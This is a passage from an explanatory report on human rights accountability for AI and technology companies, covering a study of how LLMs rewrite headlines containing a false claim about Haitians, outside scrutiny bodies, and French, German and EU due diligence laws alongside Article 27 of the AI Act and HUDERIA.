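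Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% did so by implication and 18.5% not at all. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%), and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick most often (24.8%). But Claude's uncorrected headlines were the most likely to mention Haitians, at 72.8%. Raman and colleagues conclude that Claude's failures, though rarer, put more of the risk on the targeted group.

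This conclusion is doubtful. About 10% of Claude's headlines both failed to correct the claim and mentioned Haitians (0.138 × 0.728). The lowest rate of such mentions for any model was 51.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even at that rate, LLaMA's share would be about 13% (0.248 × 0.519). A Haitian reader would therefore have met more harmful headlines from LLaMA than from Claude. An evaluator using the method needs to compare the combined rates before deciding which model is riskier for a group.

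The sorting was also imperfect. The researchers labeled the full set of headlines by keyword, and these labels agreed with human labels about 79% of the time, so small differences between models may be noise. One headline they give as an example of "no correction" is about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population and does not mention pets.

For freedom of thought, they measured whether the models changed the political slant of the original headlines. The models significantly amplified the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. The researchers nonetheless rated the likelihood of harm to this right as high, partly because all five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the journalists had. Another evaluator could choose a lower rating based on the same numbers, but the measurements make such a disagreement easier to see.

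The five models are now well out of date, and the researchers warn that their measures suit American political news and would need substantial changes for medicine or law. But BSR or Facebook could have used the general procedure to fill the largest gap in the Myanmar study, by testing how often the News Feed promoted posts against the Rohingya over other posts and how many people saw them.

### Outside checks

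A company that assesses itself, or pays someone else to assess it, chooses what to examine and usually decides how much to publish. Three kinds of outside scrutiny reduce that control to different degrees.

The Global Network Initiative, launched in 2008, is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. Google was a founding member, and Facebook joined in 2013. Its principles cover freedom of expression and privacy, especially when a government demands user data or the removal of content. An independent assessor examines each member company's policies and how it handled particular cases, then reports confidentially to the Initiative's board, which includes companies as well as the other groups. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time, but the public sees only a summary.

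Google passed its third Global Network Initiative assessment under this "good faith" standard. Google's *Respecting rights* adds that senior managers oversee the work and update the company's board every quarter. The standard is undemanding, because a company can meet it while doing considerable harm. The Initiative's scope is also limited. Its principles were mainly about protecting users from government demands, but in Myanmar officials were using Facebook to attack a minority. Facebook was already a member when civil society leaders from Myanmar came to California to warn it about incitement. When Facebook published BSR's study, the Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) praised the company for releasing the full text.

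Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scores large technology and telecommunications companies on what they publish about their governance, freedom of expression and privacy, so it does not need their cooperation. Since 2020 its indicators have covered algorithmic systems, including whether a company commits itself to human rights when it develops algorithms, explains how it ranks and recommends content, and assesses the effects of its algorithms on rights. The scores make companies comparable and give campaigners specific demands to make. But they measure disclosure, so a company with excellent policies and poor conduct can outrank a better-behaved company that publishes little.

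Investors can question managers and put proposals to a vote. Shareholders of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have asked for human rights impact assessments of targeted advertising, which uses AI to decide who sees which ads. Such proposals are normally advisory, so the board may ignore one even if it passes.

At these two companies, a shareholder proposal is also very unlikely to pass without the consent of the founders, whose shares carry ten votes each and together give them a majority. When the founders oppose a proposal, the published result understates its support among other shareholders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that founders control 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal that receives 20% overall. Half of the other votes (20 out of 40) went to the proposal.

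Investors also work together outside shareholder meetings. One coalition has spent three years asking companies about ethical AI, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025) reports how responsive each company has been. Naming the unresponsive ones may put some pressure on them, at least where managers care what these investors think.

### Whether companies answer allegations

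The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* contains the longest record of how technology companies respond to accusations from outsiders. When journalists or campaigners accuse a company of abuse, the Centre invites the company to reply. Between 2013 and 2023 it sent more than 700 such requests to over 300 technology companies and received answers to 48%, a lower response rate than in the clothing, natural resources or food sectors. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. The Centre was contacting more companies by the end of this period, which could explain part of the fall, but it still considers the decline worrying.

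Members of the Global Network Initiative answered 60% of 113 requests. This does not show that joining makes companies more accountable, because companies that already take such questions seriously are more likely to join, and large members have staff whose job is to answer letters. A few companies may also account for most of the result, since Meta received 43 requests and Google 19, which together would be more than half of the members' total.

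Figures for the UN Global Compact support the same conclusion. It asks members to report on their own progress and does not send assessors, and its members answered 65% of requests. If independent assessment made companies responsive, one would expect a higher rate from members of the Global Network Initiative. A fairer test would compare the same companies before and after they joined, but it would still measure only whether they replied, and a reply may be a flat denial.

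Human rights policies have the same weakness when used as evidence. Companies with such a policy answered 62% of requests, while those with no policy, code of conduct or transparency report answered 36%. Yet Apple, whose human rights policy draws on the Guiding Principles, answered none of the 13 requests it received.

### Policies on paper

Several of the largest AI developers cite the Guiding Principles in public commitments. Microsoft and Amazon do so in general statements on human rights, Meta in its 2021 policy, and Google in its human rights commitments. Google has also described human rights due diligence as part of how it reviews new AI projects. These commitments cover each company as a whole, so they apply to its AI products even where they do not discuss those products in detail.

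A company can also withdraw its voluntary commitments. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In February 2025 Google removed its whole list of uses it would not pursue, including that one, and needed no outside approval to do so. The new version still mentions human rights, but as something that oversight and due diligence should help the company respect.

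Human rights assessment of AI is rare among companies in general. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) examined public information from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, most of which presumably use AI more than they develop it. About 44% publicly described an AI strategy and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee, but only 12% reported a policy ensuring human oversight of AI systems.

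Some 72% of the companies reported no assessment of AI's impact of any kind. Of the remainder, 7% reported human rights impact assessments. That appears to mean 7% of about 830 companies, or roughly 58 in the whole sample. Thomson Reuters overstates the 72% figure by saying these companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", since some may carry out assessments and keep them private. But a company that discloses nothing falls short of Principle 21, on communication. Only 13% of the companies said their strategy followed a formal governance framework for AI, and just over half of those named the EU's AI Act.

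## Laws that make due diligence compulsory

No court or UN body can rule that a company has breached the Guiding Principles. People harmed by an AI system can complain to the company, but it does not have to reply, and technology companies have not answered about half of the allegations put to them. Some governments have responded by writing parts of the second pillar into law.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

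About 50 governments have signed up to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and each must run a National Contact Point to hear complaints. In 2011 the OECD added a human rights chapter modelled on the Guiding Principles, so complaints under it concern much the same conduct. A campaign group or union can file one even if it did not suffer the harm itself. The contact point first decides whether the complaint merits examination and, if it does, offers mediation. If mediation fails, some contact points state publicly whether the company followed the guidelines, while others only make recommendations.

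The best-known technology case began in February 2013, when Privacy International and four other groups complained to the British office about Gamma International, which sold spyware called FinFisher. They alleged that Bahrain's government had used it against pro-democracy activists. The two sides reached no settlement, and the office published its final statement in early 2015. It could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but found that the company lacked the human rights policy and due diligence that the guidelines call for. It recommended that Gamma cooperate with any official remedy process for victims. A year later the office reported that Gamma had shown no progress.

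The activists therefore got a public finding against the company but no compensation. The office also could not make Gamma disclose its customers, and the complaint depended on that evidence. Someone complaining about an AI developer would face the same difficulty, since the developer holds the test results and knows who uses the model.

### France's duty of vigilance

France passed the first general due diligence law in March 2017. It applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" covering itself, the companies it controls, and the suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship. The plan has five parts:

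- a map of risks, in order of priority
- procedures for assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers
- action to prevent or reduce serious harm
- an alert mechanism, drawn up with the unions
- a system for monitoring whether the measures work

No agency supervises compliance with the law. Anyone with standing can give a company formal notice and, after three months, ask a Paris court to order it to comply. Victims can claim damages, but they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury. Parliament had also included civil fines, but the Constitutional Council struck them out because the duties were too vague to justify punishing a breach.

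The first judgment on the merits came in December 2023, after the union SUD PTT sued La Poste, the French postal group. The court found La Poste's risk map so general that it did not show which activities or suppliers were most dangerous. It ordered La Poste to draw up a more specific map, assess subcontractors based on that map, consult the unions on the alert mechanism, and set up real monitoring. But the court refused to impose the safety measures the union wanted and set no penalty for delay. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in June 2025.

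To satisfy a court under this law, an AI company would probably have to say which of its products threaten which people, not just make general statements about bias. A court following La Poste would still leave the choice of tests and safeguards to the company.

### Germany's supply chain act

Germany relies on a public agency to enforce due diligence. Its supply chain act of 2021 took effect in 2023 and has applied since 2024 to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must analyse risks in their own business and at direct suppliers, act on what they find and run a complaints procedure. They must examine indirect suppliers only if they have concrete indications of a violation. The federal agency, BAFA, can fine large companies up to 2% of worldwide turnover. The act creates no right to damages, but unions and campaign groups may bring claims on victims' behalf under other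 laws.

The government has since weakened the act. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' annual reports and restrict fines to serious violations. In July 2026 the governing coalition decided to adopt the EU's much higher size thresholds, which would leave about 150 companies covered (van Rinsum, *Reformpaket der Koalition*, 2026). The act still applies, but ZDFheute's *Reiche bremst Lieferkettengesetz aus* reports that hardly anyone checks compliance. According to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, the economy ministry under Katherina Reiche has systematically weakened BAFA's controls.

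Campaigners commissioned a legal opinion on whether Germany may cut its law back like this, because the EU directive contains a clause against using the directive to lower existing protection. The clause's current wording favours the government, because a sentence the EU added in 2026 expressly allows member states to adjust their due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the directive.

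### The EU directive before and after the Omnibus

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in June 2024. A directive binds companies only once member states have turned it into national law, and the EU has twice postponed the deadline for doing so. In April 2025, *Directive (EU) 2025/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as "stop-the-clock", gave governments and the first group of companies an extra year. In February 2026, the "Omnibus" package, enacted as *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed the rules further and changed their substance.

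The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a consolidated text from before the Omnibus, contains the original thresholds and liability rules. The later version (2026) contains the current terms.

| | 2024 terms | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
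| Non-EU companies | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Civil liability | EU-wide right to damages for intentional or negligent failures | National law decides whether the company is liable |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | 26 July 2026 | 26 July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages, from July 2027 to July 2029 | From 26 July 2029 |

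The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre puts the reduction in scope at 70%. It cites a count by the Dutch research group SOMO, which found 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU.

The surviving duties still closely follow the steps of the Guiding Principles, from policy to public reporting, and include a complaints procedure. A company must provide remedy for harm that it caused or "jointly caused", which roughly corresponds to "contributing" to harm in the Guiding Principles. If only a business partner caused the harm, remedy is voluntary. Unlike the Guiding Principles, the directive gives severity and likelihood equal weight when companies rank harms, so a company could more easily justify postponing work on a severe but unlikely harm.

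Anyone with objective grounds can report a company to the national supervisor, which must assess the report and give reasons for its conclusion. The supervisor can investigate, order a company to stop a violation, require remedy and impose fines, which are much stronger powers than a National Contact Point has.

Victims seeking damages lost more in the Omnibus. It ended EU-wide liability, which the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) counts among the significant changes. It also dropped the 2024 text's requirements that governments let unions and campaign groups sue on a victim's behalf, and that the liability rules apply even where foreign law would normally govern the claim. Without the second requirement, a worker in Kenya who labels data for an AI company and sues it in a European court may have to rely on Kenyan law, because the court would usually apply the law of the place where the harm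 happened.

Claimants still have some help. A company that is liable under national law must pay full compensation. Claimants have at least five years to sue, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. Such an order might have settled whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain.

The three laws now compare as follows.

| | France | Germany | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
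| Companies covered | 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | 1,000 employees in Germany; the coalition plans to adopt the EU thresholds | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; non-EU companies by EU turnover only |
| Main duty | Publish and carry out a vigilance plan | Manage risks in the company's own business and at direct suppliers | Due diligence across the company, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities" |
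| Enforcement | Paris court, when someone sues | BAFA | National supervisors |
| Damages | Yes, if the failure caused the harm | None under the act itself | Only if national law provides for them |

### Would the directive cover an AI developer?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon earn far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, so the directive covers their AI work along with the rest of their business. Whether it covers a specialised developer depends on where the developer is based.

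A hypothetical American developer with a worldwide turnover of €8 billion, 15% of it from the EU, has an EU turnover of €1.2 billion. That would have been well above the 2024 threshold but is below the new one. If the EU share rose to 20%, or €1.6 billion, and stayed there for a second year, the directive would apply even if the developer had only a few hundred employees. A developer formed in the EU with the same turnover would remain exempt until it had more than 5,000 employees. An employee threshold suits AI companies badly because they can reach a very large number of people with a small staff.

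A developer above the threshold must examine its "chain of activities", which the directive defines differently for suppliers and customers. Upstream, the chain includes the design, manufacture and supply of whatever goes into the product or service. For an AI developer, that should include chip makers and the firms that employ data labellers. The rights listed in the directive's annex include fair wages and safe working conditions, so the directive is well suited to addressing harm to these workers.

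Downstream, the chain covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only when a business partner does this for the company or on its behalf. It does not cover a customer's use of the product. In the earlier hiring example, neither the software firm nor the employer distributes the model for the developer, so this downstream rule does not require the developer to examine what they do. The Guiding Principles, by contrast, would require the developer to use its leverage.

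A lawyer for the applicants could argue that the harm arises from the developer's own operations, because its engineers designed and tested the model. The text gives this argument some support, since its definition of stakeholders includes people affected by a company's products and services, and its list of measures includes changes to design. The argument is fairly strong for a chatbot that the developer runs itself, but weaker for the hiring tool, where two other companies made the choices that excluded the applicants. Courts can't settle the question under the new national laws until those laws start to apply, which will be in 2029 for most countries.

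The annex's choice of rights also matters for AI. It lists privacy and unequal treatment in employment but not freedom of expression. Harm to an unlisted right counts only if the right appears in one of the treaties the annex names, a company can abuse it, the abuse directly impairs an interest the treaty protects, and the company could reasonably have foreseen the risk. The annex does not name the UN convention on disability rights, so the rejected applicants would have to rely on more general provisions.

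Large buyers may give the directive more influence over AI than these limits suggest. A multinational employer that meets the thresholds must assess discrimination in its own recruitment, whether or not it uses software. It would have good reason to demand test results from the firm that supplies its hiring software, and that firm could demand them from the AI developer.

### The dispute over the cutbacks

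The European Union justifies the Omnibus mainly on grounds of cost and competitiveness. The Omnibus's preamble quotes a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence framework "a major source of regulatory burden". The EU also argues that the largest companies have the most influence over their suppliers and the most money to spend on due diligence, so the law achieves most by concentrating on them. Uniform rules also spare companies from following a different procedure in each country. The first delay had a practical purpose too, since companies would otherwise have had to prepare before the European Commission had published its guidelines.

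Some of this is persuasive. A small supplier may receive a different questionnaire from every large customer and learn nothing from any of them. To address this, the Omnibus has a company first identify its riskiest areas from information it can reasonably obtain. The company may then question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot get the answer another way.

Critics object that governments are abandoning the policy itself. *Aushöhlung des Lieferkettengesetzes* (van Rinsum, 2026), a comment piece in the German newspaper *taz*, argues that the rollback serves large corporations and is happening step by step. Van Rinsum blames the Greens for starting it in Germany and the conservatives for continuing it.

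The case for the cutbacks is weakest on civil liability. Shorter questionnaires save money for companies that behave well, but removing a right to damages mainly saves money for companies that have negligently harmed someone. Supporters could answer that even a careful company pays for lawyers and insurance against claims that fail. But national liability rules remain, so a company operating in several countries still has to prepare for such claims, now under rules that differ by country, which fits poorly with the aim of uniformity.

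The argument about size is also less convincing for AI than for manufacturing. A clothing company with 50,000 employees probably has more influence over factories than one with 500, but a software company's influence depends much more on how many people its systems affect.

Due diligence rules in the EU could still become stricter. By July 2031 the European Commission must review whether to restore the 2024 thresholds, cover high-risk sectors separately and change the definition of the chain of activities. National governments may adopt stricter rules for specific products, services or situations, and the directive's preamble mentions "emerging specific risks" as a reason. A country could probably use this provision to require due diligence for AI hiring tools, but not for its whole technology industry, because the preamble excludes rules that cover an entire sector.

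### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something similar to a human rights impact assessment. Under Article 27, certain deployers must assess how a high-risk AI system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as education, employment and welfare. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

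The assessment must set out:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often it will do so
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, and updates the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer.

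Deployers were originally due to start complying in August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply face no new obligations until someone significantly changes their design, though the Act sets a final compliance deadline for systems that public authorities use.

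Article 27 of the EU AI Act keeps the assessment step of the Guiding Principles and some of the planning that follows. It does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, rank harms by severity or compensate anyone. The assessment must describe a complaint procedure, and the Act separately lets people complain to the regulator. A rejected applicant would still have to claim damages under discrimination or data protection law.

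Article 27 leaves large gaps in who must make an assessment. A public hospital that used the hiring tool would have to make one, but an ordinary private employer would not, even if it rejected far more applicants. The developer never has to make one under this article. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, which partly fills these gaps. But that duty concerns the system they place on the market, and they may know little about how a particular employer will use it.

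Enforcement of Article 27 is also uncertain. The article is missing from the Act's main list of offences, which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so penalties largely depend on national rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can also fine companies for breaches outside that list, but only for systems it supervises directly. This power doesn't cover a company that only deploys another company's system.

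### HUDERIA and the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted a broader method called HUDERIA in November 2024. This four-part method assesses how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Developers as well as deployers can use it at any stage of a system's life.

1. A context-based risk analysis looks at the system's purpose, how its makers built it and where it will operate. The result helps the organisation decide whether the system needs a fuller assessment, or whether it should abandon the project.
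2. Stakeholder engagement identifies the people the system may affect and brings in their views.
3. The risk and impact assessment estimates how grave each potential harm is, how many people it would reach, whether it could be undone, and how probable it is.
4. The mitigation plan sets out how to avoid or reduce the harms, and how people can obtain remedy for those that occur.

The organisation then repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

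HUDERIA is much closer to the Guiding Principles than Article 27 is. It keeps consultation, access to remedy and the three factors used to judge severity. It also includes democracy and the rule of law, so it can cover some of the collective harms that an assessment confined to individual rights may miss. But it applies to one system at a time, so it does not replace a company-wide policy or senior managers' responsibility for results. It is also non-binding guidance, so in the hiring example the developer, the software firm and the employer could each apply it to their own part, or all three could leave it to the others.

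HUDERIA accompanies the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Convention requires states to have the risks of AI systems assessed and reduced, and to provide effective remedies when those systems violate human rights. States may use or adapt HUDERIA to assess and reduce the risks, or choose another method.

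The treaty places its duties on states. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore join without requiring private developers to use HUDERIA or anything as thorough.

The Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed within a year of its opening for signature in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind a country to carry out a treaty. The Convention was still not in force in September 2025.
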